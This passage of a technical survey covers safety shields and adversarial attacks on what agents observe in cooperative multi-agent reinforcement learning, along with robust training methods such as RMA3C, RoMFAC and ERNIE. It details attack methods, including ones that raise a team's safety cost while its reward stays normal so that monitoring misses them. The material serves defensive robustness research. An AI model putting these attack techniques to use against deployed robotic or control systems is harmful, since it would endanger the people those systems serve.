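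The last row shows the promise from Adalat and colleagues' example, always to play 0. It protects the team against any confusion between x and y, because agent 2's list is the same in both. But it also stops agent 2 from playing 1 in y, where that would be harmless. A designer who expects false states should therefore prefer promises that stay the same across states an agent might confuse.

Even rare misreadings can make a collision likely over many visits. If agent 2 misreads x as y on 2% of visits, and its policy plays 1 whenever it reads y, the chance of at least one collision in 50 visits is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. An adversary that can choose when to send the false report can cause a collision in a single visit.

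### Allowing for every state an observation permits

As with the robust barrier condition, an agent that cannot tell x from y should use only actions that are on its lists for both. Agent 2's lists are {0} and {0,1}, so it plays 0, and the shield's proof holds again.

Brorholt and colleagues apply the same caution to shields for agents that see only part of the state. An observation must count as safe only if every state that fits it is safe. In their example, each agent sees one of the state's two numbers, and only the state (1,1) is unsafe. If one safe state were enough, the shields would let both agents move to 1, and the team could reach (1,1).

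The lists of safe actions for different states may have no action in common. For example, a robot unsure of its position may have no way to steer that is safe in every position it could be in. Memory can help rule out states that cannot follow the previous one, but a shield with memory must track sets of possible states, and a model with 20 states has more than a million such sets.

Shielding a team is harder still, because agents with different observations rule out different states. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) address this case in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, noting that earlier shields for teams required all agents to observe the same information. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) continues this work for Dec-POMDPs. Such methods have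 limits. Melcer's poster cites a 2004 paper by Tripakis on undecidable problems of decentralised observation and control, meaning problems for which no algorithm can solve every instance.

A shield that guarantees safety under sensor noise also guarantees it against an adversary that adapts to the team's policy, as long as the adversary can produce only the reports that the noise could. The shield must already cover every possible sequence of reports, however unlikely, and the adversary can only pick one of them. A designer can therefore protect against all perturbations within a given budget by treating every report within that budget as possible.

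### When the model is wrong or only gives probabilities

All these guarantees depend on the finite model, which can be coarse as long as it includes everything that could lead to a violation. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that low-resolution satellite images could be enough to shield a team of rescue robots, which would still have to learn the details of the terrain. But if the model omits an outcome that can happen, the shield may allow an action that leads out of the winning region.

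Xiao and colleagues also tested dynamic shields that used a neural network model of the dynamics, trained on 300,000 simulated runs. The safety rate stayed above 90% with up to eight agents, whereas there had been no collisions with shields that used the true dynamics. This test also removed the agents' brake action, so the learned model may not be the only cause of the drop. The researchers acknowledge that errors in a learned model can accumulate and weaken the guarantee.

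*Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2025) presents a method for learning a shield when the designer supplies neither a model nor a safety rule. The method is for cooperative teams that observe the full state, so it does not address false state observations.

Adding every conceivable outcome to the model doesn't solve the problem either, because it can make the shield too restrictive. Suppose the brakes of the robot on the row of cells may fail at any step, leaving its speed unchanged. The game allows for failure at every step, so the only winning states are those in which the robot stands still, and the shield never lets it move. Yet if the brakes fail 1% of the time, independently at each step, a robot that brakes at speed 1 with one free cell ahead has only a one in 10,000 chance of a collision.

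Probabilistic shields take such numbers into account. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, control one agent among others whose behaviour is known as probabilities. For each available action t, their shield computes the lowest probability p(t) of a violation within a fixed number of steps, assuming that the agent chooses as safely as possible afterwards. If p* is the lowest of these values, the shield allows the actions with

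δ · p(t) ≤ p*

where δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5 and a safest action that carries a 1% risk, the shield allows risks of up to 2%. If the safest action carries 20%, it allows up to 40%. The agent always has at least one action, but the limit on risk rises exactly when the situation is dangerous.

They tested the shield in a two-player version of the computer game Snake, where it protected one snake from collisions with the other. It looked 15 steps ahead and did its calculations while the snake moved along a corridor, before the next decision. The shielded snake won about 96% of games, compared with 54% without a shield. Computing time grew exponentially with the number of steps the shield looked ahead. It stayed under a second for up to 17 steps, but averaged more than 10 seconds for close to 30.

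Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a softer correction that blocks nothing outright unless it is certain to be unsafe. The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each action by the probability that the action is safe, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / P(safe | s)

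This makes the agent safer on average but does not guarantee safety at any particular step. Suppose agent 2 reads y and knows there is a 10% chance that the true state is x, where agent 1 will enter. Action 0 is certainly safe, and action 1 is safe with probability 0.9. If the policy plays action 1 with probability 0.9, the shield reduces this only to 0.81/0.91, or about 0.89, so the chance of a collision falls from 9% to 8.9%. Könighofer and colleagues' rule would block action 1 for any δ above zero, because action 0 carries no risk.

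Chatterji and Acar's own tests concern cooperation rather than collisions. In the Stag-Hunt game, two players earn most if both hunt a stag, but a player who hunts one alone loses out. Unshielded agents hunted hares and earned 1.99 per step, while shielded agents earned 5. That shield forbade hunting hares, so its designers had already supplied the solution. In a version played on a grid, a strong shield raised the reward per episode from about 14 to 387, but the agents also made twice as many failed attempts to hunt a stag alone. The safety measure was how well the agents followed the shield's rules for cooperating, and it did not include those failures.

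Probabilities help against random sensor errors whose frequency the designer knows, but they offer little protection against an attack. The 10% in the example depends on how often the sensor confuses the two states by accident, and an adversary can make the sensor report y whenever the team is in x. The shield would still use 10%, although the true risk after each such report could be close to 100%.

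## Simulated attacks on what agents observe

The theory of false states guarantees that a worst adversary exists for any fixed team policy, but it does not quantify the damage an attacker could do to a particular trained team. Researchers measure that damage in simulators by training a team, freezing its policies, and letting an attacking algorithm alter what some of the agents observe.

### One misled agent in a team of five

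Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) ran the first study of such attacks on a cooperative team, *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in the computer game StarCraft II in which each agent controls one unit. They trained one side with QMIX, and the game's built-in AI controlled the other. Each side had two Stalkers and three Zealots. The maximum reward is 20 per battle.

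The attacker could alter the observations of one Stalker, chosen in advance, and had no access to the other four agents. It first used reinforcement learning to train a harmful policy for the victim, with a reward that rose as the team's reward fell. This required only running the team and watching the results. At each step of the battle, the attacker then searched for a small change to the victim's observation that would make the victim's own network choose the action the harmful policy would take. For this it needed the network's parameters, to calculate how each observed number affects the score of each action.

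The team's average reward fell from 20 to 9.4, and its win rate from 98.9% to 0%. The false observations lowered the reward by 10.62, almost as much as direct control of the victim did (10.65). The victim typically left its team at the start, hid until the others were nearly beaten, and then walked up to the enemy and died. Sometimes it lured teammates away.

An observation in this battle consists of 96 numbers between −1 and 1. The attack changed them by an average total of 8.3 (the L1 norm, or sum of the sizes of the changes). That is less than 0.09 per number if spread evenly, but the attack alters two numbers at a time and can move each a long way. A total of 8 is enough to move four numbers from one end of their range to the other. Such a total is hard to compare with a perturbation budget of d = 0.1 per coordinate, which would allow a larger total, 9.6, but could never make a nearly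 dead enemy look healthy.

### Wrong actions that do little harm

An attack can make an agent make mistakes constantly without hurting the team much. To see which mistakes matter, Lin and colleagues chose the victim's actions directly, playing 500 games under each of several rules.

| How the victim's action is chosen | Average reward | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| By its own policy, without an attack | 20.00 | 99.8% |
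| At random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| Lowest team value according to QMIX's mixing network | 10.58 | 1.4% |
| Lowest score in the victim's own network | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| By a policy trained to lower the team's reward | 9.39 | 0% |

Under a standard attack on the observation, which did not aim at any particular harmful action, the team won 28.7% of its games, far more than when the attacked agent acted at random. Such an attack only pushes the agent away from its first choice, and its second choice may be nearly as good.

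The most harmful actions can be the hardest to induce. When the attack changed the observation in fixed steps of 0.1, the team kept 83% of its wins if the attack aimed for the actions of the trained harmful policy, but 2% if it aimed for the victim's own lowest-scored action. Lin and colleagues tried training the harmful policy to avoid actions that the victim's network scored far below its first choice. This barely strengthened the attack at the same step size, but letting the attack take larger steps after a failed attempt reduced the team's win rate to zero.

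The difference between error and harm is even clearer in *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026), which attacked messages between agents. In one test, up to 20 cars shared their observations as they drove through four intersections, and each car could only stop or go. The attacker knew the whole system. At each attacked step, it changed some of the messages one car received, each by a distance of at most 1. The table compares rules for choosing which car to attack and when, with attacks on about half of all steps.

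| When and whom the attack strikes | Victim's action changed | Collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.14 |
| High ratio of best to worst action score | 100% | 0.16 |
| High best score | 100% | 2.83 |
| Large gap between best and worst score | 96% | 15.23 |
| Messages with a strong influence on the worst action | 99% | 18.03 |

The rule in the second row changed the victim's action every time but caused almost no extra collisions. This is probably because a needless stop usually delays a car only briefly, whereas driving on at the wrong time can cause a crash.

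Some attacks improved performance. In a navigation task with three agents, several attacks raised the reward from 1.56 to about 2 when applied to a quarter of the steps, but cut it to between 0.5 and 0.7 when applied to three quarters. Standen and colleagues attribute such gains to policies stuck in a local optimum, where a forced deviation can lead to a better outcome. They also found that cars were much harder to mislead when they exchanged short learned messages instead of full observations. No attack on these cars caused more than 0.67 collisions per episode in the large traffic network.

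### Why one agent can be enough

Lin and colleagues' result is partly due to how much losing one unit matters in an evenly matched battle. A victim that hides leaves four units to fight five. In a textbook model of combat where all units are equally strong and can all fire at once, the five win with three survivors, because 5² − 4² = 3². The team lost nearly every game even when the victim acted at random. Lin and colleagues did not report a test with the victim removed, which would show how much additional harm a misled agent does.

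Teammates' reliance on the victim can add to the harm. Suppose two robots earn 10 points for lifting a crate together, but lose 5 if only one of them lifts. Waiting earns nothing, so lifting is worthwhile if the partner lifts more than a third of the time. In training the partner nearly always does, so each robot learns to lift. If an attacker then misleads one robot so that it lifts only one time in five, its partner loses an average of 2 points per attempt. The partner's own observation may be correct, but it keeps lifting because its policy is frozen.

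QMIX's value estimates rely on teammates acting well, because each training update assumes that every agent will take its top-scoring action at the next step. The estimates are therefore poor guides to what happens when a teammate repeatedly chooses bad actions. They can also mislead attackers. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, the actions that the mixing network rated worst did less damage than those of a policy trained on the actual consequences.

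An attacker can also disrupt a team's coordination by hiding its members from one another. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* divides the agents into two groups and zeroes the parts of the first group's observations that carry the most information about the second group's actions. In a StarCraft battle with one agent in the first group and seven in the second, the zeroed values were those that showed the seven teammates' positions. The paper argues that closely coordinated teams are brittle when their interaction is disrupted because they rarely encounter this in training.

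### Choosing the victim and the moment

An attacker that can switch victims during a game can target whichever agent matters most at each moment. *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Liu, 2023) tests this on four StarCraft teams. At every step, the attack searches for the one or two agents, and the wrong actions for them, that would lower the team's expected reward most. It then uses the parameters of those agents' networks to alter their observations by at most 0.1 per coordinate. The table shows win rates for teams trained with QMIX.

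| Team | No attack | One victim per step | Two victims per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Marines | 97% | 84% | 29% |
| 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | 97% | 52% | 10% |
| 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 90% | 32% | 0% |
| 3 Stalkers, 6 Zealots | 90% | 35% | 6% |

The second row is the battle that Lin and colleagues used. When the perturbation to each coordinate was capped at 0.1, attacking one agent made the team lose about half its games rather than all of them, so whether attacking one agent is enough depends on how large the perturbation can be. Random noise within the same cap was almost harmless, and every QMIX team still won at least 90% of its games.

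For comparison, Zhou and Liu ran an attack that picks its victims at random and ignores the effect on the team. With one victim, the team of three Stalkers and five Zealots won 65% of its games under this attack and 32% under the targeted one. They played only 32 games per setting, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. Choosing the victim helped less against the team of eight Marines, which all do the same job, and another attack with random victims did slightly better.

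Zhou and Liu also learned a new value estimate instead of relying on the one from the team's training. They learned it from games in which the agents sometimes took random actions, so it included the results of mistakes. The new estimate made the most difference against teams trained with VDN, a simpler method related to QMIX that adds up the agents' scores. With one victim, a VDN team of three Stalkers and five Zealots won 42% of its games when the attack used the original estimate, but only 6% when it used the new one.

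An agent's position matters in large teams. In *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) studied simulated groups of 50 to 400 agents. Their attacker picks its victims once, at the start of an episode, and controls their actions directly, which is at least as powerful as misleading them. It can train the harmful policies without access to the victims' networks.

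In a battle game with 144 agents, taking over 18 random agents left the team with a reward of 731, compared with 505 when the method selected the 18. With 8 victims in a team of 64, the choice made little difference (298 for random victims, 282 for selected ones). The most vulnerable agents in the battle game were those facing the enemy. In a taxi simulation, they were those near the centre, where most passengers were. A hostile taxi also did harm indirectly, by blocking others on their way to the centre.

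### Attackers with less information

Real attackers will seldom have a copy of the victim's network. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker sees only the agents' observations and actions. The attacker trains its own networks to imitate the agents, uses these copies to work out false observations, and relies on the real agents making the same mistakes. It still needs considerable access beforehand, because it practises in the environment and may override the agents' actions while practising.

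In each of eight environments, the attack misled one agent per step, choosing a new target each time. It changed each coordinate of that agent's observation by at most 0.10 to 0.19, depending on the environment. Two StarCraft teams and two football teams, all with fewer than ten agents, went from winning every game to winning none. A team of 27 Marines facing 30 opponents did better, but its win rate fell from 94% to 28%. Losing one Marine in 27 would hardly explain that drop on its own, but the attack can mislead a different Marine at every step, and an outnumbered team has little margin for error.

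Chen and colleagues also ran Lin and colleagues' method on these teams. The eight Marines still won 32% of their games against it, so the original result of zero wins did not carry over even to another battle in the same game. Random noise was also harmful when it was large and reached every agent. With changes of up to 0.33 in all their observations, the eight Marines won only 6% of their games.

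*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) gives the attacker even less access. The attacker never sees the agents' actions or rewards, and it cannot practise in the environment. It tries to make the agents disagree about the state of the world, and does not look for harmful actions. StarCraft teams, for example, usually fire together at the weakest enemy, but they scatter their fire if each agent sees a different enemy as the weakest.

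In one version of the attack, called Misalign, the attacker can read the observations before altering them. The attacker trains a network to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates, then looks for small changes to the observations that make the predictions as wrong as possible. This assumes that when agents' views of the world match, their observations can be predicted from one another. Recordings of 1,000 time steps were enough to train the network.

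The other version, Hadamard, cannot read anything. It adds a fixed pattern to each agent's observation. Any two agents' patterns are perpendicular, which means that multiplying them number by number and adding the products gives zero. For observations with four numbers and a budget of 0.1, the patterns for three agents could be (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1).

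Andam and colleagues tested both versions on 22 foraging, warehouse robot and StarCraft tasks with 3 to 27 agents. In six of the ten foraging tasks, at least one version did at least as much damage as an attack that imitates the agents. In two StarCraft battles, Misalign came close to an attack with full knowledge of the networks, but that attack only made each agent's best action less likely, so a stronger attack with the same knowledge is possible. In three of the six StarCraft battles, Hadamard was not clearly better than random noise.

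These attackers compensate for their limited knowledge by attacking more agents. Misalign remained strong only when it altered the observations of at least half the team. The prediction network also helped to choose which agents to attack. In a foraging task that required all three agents to act together, Hadamard attacked two of them, and using the network to choose which two reduced the return by up to a further 58% of its normal value.

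The team often still finished its task but took longer. In the foraging tests, episodes lasted up to 286% longer at the largest budget, 0.75 per coordinate. At a budget of 0.1, they ranged from 6% shorter to 34% longer.

### From lost games to failure rates

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but not how often teams in use would fail. That depends on how often attackers reach the sensors and how often ordinary errors happen to resemble an attack. Because the attacking algorithm searches for the rare false observations that do the most harm, its success rate may be far higher than the rate at which natural errors cause failure.

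Some of the false observations might also be impossible to produce with real sensors. A StarCraft agent observes another unit's distance and its relative x and y positions as separate numbers. With all three on the same scale, a unit at x = 0.3 and y = 0.4 must be 0.5 away, but an attack that can alter each number separately could change the distance to 0.6. A simple consistency check would catch this, although an attacker that knew about the check could alter all three numbers so that they still agreed.

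A weak simulated attack can also make a team look safer than it is. Zhou and Liu tested an attack that trains networks to generate false observations for all the agents. With two victims, the QMIX teams still won between 74% and 100% of their games, apparently because the space of possible false observations was too large for the networks to learn. Under Zhou and Liu's own attack, with the same budget and number of victims, the teams won at most 29%.

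Separate attack studies use different budgets, victims and games, which also makes it hard to rank training methods from their results. Li and colleagues' large sweep of training settings is better suited to comparing methods because it applies the same disturbances throughout, including small errors for all agents and larger errors for one.

### More danger at the same reward

Most of these attacks are meant to lower the team's reward, and an operator could notice the drop. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) instead describes attacks meant to make a team unsafe while its reward stays normal. The attacked teams are trained to keep an expected safety cost below a limit and have no separate safety layer to correct their actions.

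The attacker has access to the agents' policies and to the critics for reward and safety cost. It searches for actions that would raise the safety cost even if the other agents made small corrections to limit the increase. It then alters the observations of a few randomly chosen agents to induce those actions.

In one test, six agents jointly performed a robot-hand task, with an attack budget of 0.06 per coordinate. The table gives results for a team trained with MAPPO-Lag, a version of MAPPO that penalises safety cost, when attacks altered three agents' observations.

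| Attack | Reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 618.7 | 0.0 |
| Random noise | 597.4 | 0.0 |
| Largest possible change in the agents' actions | 614.7 | 0.0 |
| Highest predicted safety cost | 623.5 | 18.6 |
| The same, allowing for teammates' corrections | 626.6 | 21.4 |

Changing the actions as much as possible caused no safety cost, another case in which errors did no harm. Allowing for teammates' corrections raised the cost from 18.6 to 21.4, but this increase is small compared with the spread of about 9 in each figure. With only one agent under attack, the cost still rose to 8.3 while the reward stayed at 619.3, so an operator who monitored only the reward would have had no warning.

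Computing the attack took about 0.6 seconds per step. This works in a simulator, which can pause for that long, but attacking a real robot hand as it moves would require a faster method.

Random noise may make some teams about as unsafe as an attack does. For a team trained with MACPO, another safe-learning method, random noise in three agents' observations raised the safety cost from 66.1 to 128.8, while Zhu and colleagues' attack raised it to 129.8. The noise also lowered the reward from 526 to 497, whereas the attack raised it slightly.

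## Controlled comparisons of training methods under false states

In ordinary training, agents never receive a false state, so they get no practice coping with one. Researchers have tried two main remedies. One trains adversaries alongside the agents, so the team learns from the most damaging false reports the adversaries can find. The other penalises an agent during training if a small error in its observation would change its action. These methods are hard to compare fairly because the result depends on who chooses the errors in the test and how carefully the researchers tune each method.

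### An adversary beside each agent

Han and colleagues designed RMA3C (robust multi-agent adversarial actor-critic) to look for the robust policy that their theorem shows exists. Each agent has an actor network, which chooses its actions, and an adversary network, which chooses the reports the agent receives. The adversary takes the true state as input and outputs a change to every coordinate, and the program reduces any change larger than the perturbation budget d to d. A central critic estimates the team return J.

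The actors and adversaries then update in opposite directions, a procedure called gradient descent ascent:

θ ← θ + η₁ ∂J/∂θ

φ ← φ − η₂ ∂J/∂φ

θ is the actors' parameters, φ is the adversaries' parameters, and η₁ and η₂ are the step sizes. In vehicle control, researchers have instead trained a critic to estimate the worst-case return.

Training a team against an adversary may never converge. Suppose the return is x·y, where the team controls x and the adversary controls y. The team's safest choice is x = 0, which guarantees a return of 0. But if both update at the same time with a step size of 0.1, they spiral away from the solution (0, 0). After 100 updates, they are 64% further from it than at the start. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may not converge for neural networks either.

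The test of RMA3C used cooperative navigation, in which three agents have to cover three landmarks without colliding. The perturbation budget was 1.0 per coordinate, which is very large given that agents and landmarks start at coordinates between −1 and 1. The table gives average rewards, and values nearer to zero are better. M3DDPG is a version of MADDPG that trains each agent as if its partners were trying to lower its reward.

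| Method | True states | Random noise | RMA3C's trained adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | −388.6 | −487.7 | −537.6 |
| M3DDPG | −390.9 | −479.0 | −515.9 |
| MAPPO | −381.7 | −523.8 | −572.4 |
| RMA3C | not reported | −390.2 | −400.8 |

Under attack, RMA3C did almost as well as the other methods did with true states. However, the test adversaries came from RMA3C's own training, so they may understate the baselines' weaknesses. RMA3C's agents had also trained against these adversaries throughout and could learn their patterns. For example, an agent whose adversary always shifts a landmark to the left can learn to aim further right.

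The score of −400.8 therefore measures performance against an adversary seen in training and is probably better than the worst case. A closer estimate of the worst case would require freezing each method's policies and training new adversaries against them. The baselines had some chance to adapt, because Han and colleagues also trained them under the saved adversaries.

The random-noise results are easier to interpret because the noise did not come from any method's training. RMA3C still beat the best baseline by about 19% under this noise. In a second cooperative task, where two agents guide each other to their targets, RMA3C scored −50.2 against the trained adversaries, while the best baseline scored −70.7.

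RMA3C's lead may disappear in larger teams. With six agents in cooperative navigation, RMA3C scored −3,079 under its adversaries and MAPPO scored −3,122, a difference of 1.4%. With three agents, RMA3C had led the best baseline by 22%. None of the baselines was designed for false states, so these tests also don't show whether RMA3C is better than other robust methods.

### Penalising a change of action

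Zhou and Liu (2022), in *RoMFAC*, take the second approach, for groups too large for a critic that tracks every agent separately. They start from mean-field actor-critic (MFAC), in which each agent's critic considers only the agent's own action and the average action of its neighbours. They leave the critic alone and change what the actor minimises:

−J(θ) + μ · max over ŝ of [−log π(z | ŝ)]

The action z is the agent's top choice in the true state, and ŝ ranges over the reports within the perturbation budget. The penalty is 0.11 if the agent still chooses z with probability 0.9 under the worst report, and rises to 2.3 if that probability falls to 0.1. The weight μ sets the importance of steadiness relative to return.

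A large μ makes training unstable, and a small one has no effect. RoMFAC therefore trains with μ = 0 until the policy is stable, then gradually raises μ to its maximum, drops it back to zero and repeats the cycle. Zhou and Liu used three such rounds.

The test was a simulated battle between two groups of 64 agents. An attack altered the observations of some agents on one side by up to 0.075 per coordinate. The table shows how often that side won. SA-MFAC instead keeps μ constant and gradually raises the perturbation budget during training.

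| Agents attacked | MFAC | SA-MFAC | RoMFAC, one round | RoMFAC, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 52% | 52% | 100% |
| 16 | 24% | 36% | 54% | 86% |
| 64 | 0% | 24% | 26% | 90% |

Most of the gain came from repeating the rounds. The extra training in three rounds does not explain it alone, because a version of SA-MFAC with three rounds still won only 24% of its games when all 64 agents were under attack.

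Each figure comes from 50 games, which is enough to distinguish 26% from 90%. But Zhou and Liu trained only one model per method, and another training run could have produced a better or worse model. The test attack also resembled the training attack, since both pushed agents away from their first choice without looking for the most harmful alternative. The StarCraft experiments showed that a targeted attack can do far more damage with the same budget.

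### How much steadiness guarantees

Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, offer a theoretical reason for penalising changes of action. Suppose an error of size ε changes a policy's action probabilities by a total of at most Lε, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. Then errors of that size, even if an adversary chooses them, change the expected return by at most

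2Lε / (1 − γ)²

The bound holds in any environment, but it is loose. With γ = 0.99, it equals 20,000 · Lε, while the best and worst possible returns are only 200 apart. The bound is informative only if Lε is below 0.01, when the agent behaves almost identically whatever the error. The theorem also treats the team as one agent. A team's L can be as large as the sum of its members' L values, so the guarantee weakens as the team grows.

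Bukharin and colleagues' method, ERNIE, penalises the largest difference between an agent's action probabilities at its observation and at any observation within ε of it. They found that training against this worst case could be unstable, so they calculate each policy update by accounting for how the attack would respond to it, a setup known as a Stackelberg game.

Agents in a simulated network of four traffic lights trained under normal conditions, then faced sensor noise or changes to the cars' speed, the traffic flow or the road layout. Agents trained with ERNIE had more stable rewards than those trained with the standard method. Training with random noise instead helped against random noise but did badly when the cars' speed changed. Across ten training runs per method, the best runs were equally good, but ERNIE's worst runs were much better. That would matter more than the average to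 an engineer who can do only one training run.

Training a policy to act similarly in nearby states harms performance where those states require different actions. Suppose two robots must brake at a gap of 4 m but can coast at 5 m. Penalising the difference between these actions pushes the robots either to brake unnecessarily or to coast when they should brake. Bukharin and colleagues prove that a smooth policy can come close to the best return if the rewards and transition probabilities also change smoothly with the state. Collisions break this assumption because a difference of a few centimetres can turn a near miss into a crash.

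### Newer methods of 2025 and 2026

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) combines several of these ideas. Four agents have to reach their goals on an 8 × 8 grid, and each observes only the 5 × 5 cells around it. All four use the same network, so an error that misleads one could mislead any of them.

The first method, Adv-PPO, replaces 30% of the training observations with attacked ones and penalises changes of action. It keeps the saved version of the policy that does best under attack, rather than the one with the highest normal reward. The attacks come from a frozen copy of an ordinary policy. When Ahmed let the attacker change along with the agents, the agents soon stopped exploring and settled on nearly fixed actions.

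The second method adds MACER, a step that measures how often an agent keeps its top choice when random noise is added to its observation, and trains the agent to keep that choice by a wider margin. The table shows the percentage of agents that reached their goals. The last row is for a separate network that Ahmed trained for steadiness by having it imitate an Adv-PPO team.

| Training | No attack | Average of 21 attacks | Worst attack |
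|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 95.8% | 73.3% | 2.5% |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7% | 92.4% | 59.2% |
| Adv-PPO with MACER | 95.0% | 94.8% | 77.5% |
| Steadiness by imitation | 57.5% | 61.4% | 0.8% |

The agents trained by imitation made the steadiest choices, but nearly half of them failed even without an attack. They reached situations that the original team had never faced, so they had no good example to copy. An agent that always waits would also be perfectly steady, so steady actions are not necessarily good ones.

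The figures for the worst attack need some caution. Ahmed attributes the 2.5% score to an attack that takes a single step in the most harmful direction, with a budget of 0.20. A ten-step attack with the same budget and five random starts should do at least as much damage, but the ordinary team reached 72.5% of its goals under it. The longer attack evidently failed to find the most harmful errors, so a better attack might also lower the scores of the robust teams. Under the ten-step attack, Adv-PPO with MACER reached 82.5%, a gain of only 10 points, compared with 33 points at a budget of 0.30.

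The inputs in this task are also unusually easy to repair. Every true value is 0 or 1, so rounding would undo any error smaller than 0.5. Ahmed omits such repairs to isolate the effect of training, but a real system should use them.

*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains teams against an attack that strikes one agent and then the teammates that come to its aid. Teams trained with its method, WALL, won more games than those trained with ERNIE and other robust methods, both under normal conditions and under several kinds of attack. Because the test used several attacks, it depended less on a single familiar opponent than RMA3C's did.

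### 82,620 experiments

Li and colleagues studied how much the ordinary settings of a learning algorithm affect robustness without any added defence. They compared 34 configurations, changing one of 15 settings at a time, on 18 tasks: six with simulated robot hands, six with groups of small drones, three with road traffic and three with voltage control in power networks. They trained each configuration on each task with five random seeds, which produced 3,060 teams. They evaluated each team in 27 ways, for a total of 82,620 evaluations. The experiments took about 230,000 GPU hours.

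The algorithms were MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO for teams whose members differ. The 27 evaluations consist of one without any disturbance, 13 during a disturbance and 13 after it. The disturbances were:

| What changes | How | Who is affected | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Random noise, an attack on the current step, or a learned attack | All agents (budget 0.1) or one agent (0.2) | 6 |
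| Actions | Random, worst for the current step, or learned | All agents (10% of the action probabilities) or one agent (20%) | 6 |
| Environment | Worst of 50 runs with altered parameters | All agents | 1 |

The altered parameters include physical ones, such as obstacle size, and parts of the reward, such as the collision penalty. Some of the change in return may therefore come from different scoring rather than different behaviour.

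Li and colleagues measure both robustness and resilience as expected returns, where u is the disturbance:

J_robust(π) = E[ Σ γᵗrₜ | start in s₀, with u acting throughout ]

J_resilient(π) = E[ Σ γᵗrₜ | start in sᵤ, with no further disturbance ]

The state s₀ is a normal starting state, and sᵤ is a state that the disturbance has put the team in. The first sum starts at t = 0 and the second at the time of sᵤ. Both expectations also average over the possible disturbances and starting states.

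Both formulas measure the return under disturbance, not the share of the original return that survives. If a disturbance reduces team A's return from 100 to 60 and team B's from 50 to 45, A counts as more robust, although it loses 40% and B only 10%. The resilience score also combines how well a team recovers with how far the disturbance pushed it off course. Each team starts from wherever the disturbance left it, so a team that barely moved off course has less to recover from.

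Still, a team can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In one test, small observation errors prevented two drones from hovering precisely at their goals, but they flew there without trouble once the errors stopped. In another, two drones coped with extra obstacles, but when they later started from a disturbed state closer to the goal than they ever had in training, one accelerated too hard and overshot, and neither settled properly.

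### What good cooperation predicts

Teams that did well without disturbances also tended to do well under mild ones, but this link weakened as the disturbances became more severe. For each disturbance, Li and colleagues calculated how strongly normal return predicted return under that disturbance. The strength of this link was strongly associated with the performance lost, for both robustness (r = 0.85) and resilience (r = 0.76; both p < 0.001). These figures describe how the link weakens with severity, not the correlation between cooperation and robustness.

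By definition, the robustness score becomes the normal return as a disturbance shrinks to zero, so the two must agree in that limit. The useful finding is that they stop agreeing under the severe disturbances that matter most, so a designer cannot rely on normal performance to choose a team for those conditions.

The pattern was unclear for action disturbances (r = 0.37, p = 0.19), mainly because MADDPG withstood them unusually well. Without MADDPG, the correlation rose to 0.69 and became significant, but this is weaker evidence because it excludes the cases that did not fit.

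Overall, the three algorithms were about equally robust. MADDPG did better when actions were noisy, and MAPPO and HAPPO did better under false observations. Li and colleagues attribute MADDPG's strength to the noise it adds to actions throughout training. They attribute the strength of MAPPO and HAPPO to the central critic, but MADDPG has one too, so the critic alone can't explain the difference.

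### Robustness to one disturbance and to another

Correlations provide the evidence that robustness does not carry over from one kind of disturbance to another. Robustness correlated less across observation, action and environment disturbances than within each kind (F(2, 153) = 9.53, p < 0.001), and so did resilience (F(2, 153) = 14.51, p < 0.001). Li and colleagues report a similar gap between disturbances that affect every agent and those that affect one (F(1, 142) = 4.36 and 7.00, both p < 0.05).

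The second result is less secure than the first because the analysis seems to have counted each pair of disturbances twice. Judging by the numbers in brackets, the first test used 156 correlations, but 13 disturbances form only 78 pairs. Counting each pair once would roughly halve the F values. The differences between kinds of disturbance would remain significant, but those between one agent and all agents probably would not. In either case, the tests show that the correlations are lower but do not show that they are zero.

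None of the 34 configurations included training against disturbances, so the correlations describe robustness that arises by accident and might not hold for agents deliberately trained to be robust. Li and colleagues cite the EIR-MAPPO method, whose agents learned to withstand bad actions but remained vulnerable to false observations. However, Bukharin and colleagues found that M3DDPG, which also prepares agents for bad actions, gave some protection against observation noise. A designer who expects false states should test for them directly, with errors that affect one agent and errors that affect all of them.

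### Settings that helped or hurt

Changing a single setting mattered more than changing the algorithm in 9 of the 18 tasks. The table lists the settings with the clearest average effects on cooperation, robustness and resilience together (all p < 0.001).

| Setting | What it does | Average effect | Paired t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster learning for the critic than for the actors | Value estimates keep up with the changing policies | Helped | t(161) = 10.02 |
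| Leaky ReLU | Network units still respond slightly to negative inputs | Helped | t(161) = 6.31 |
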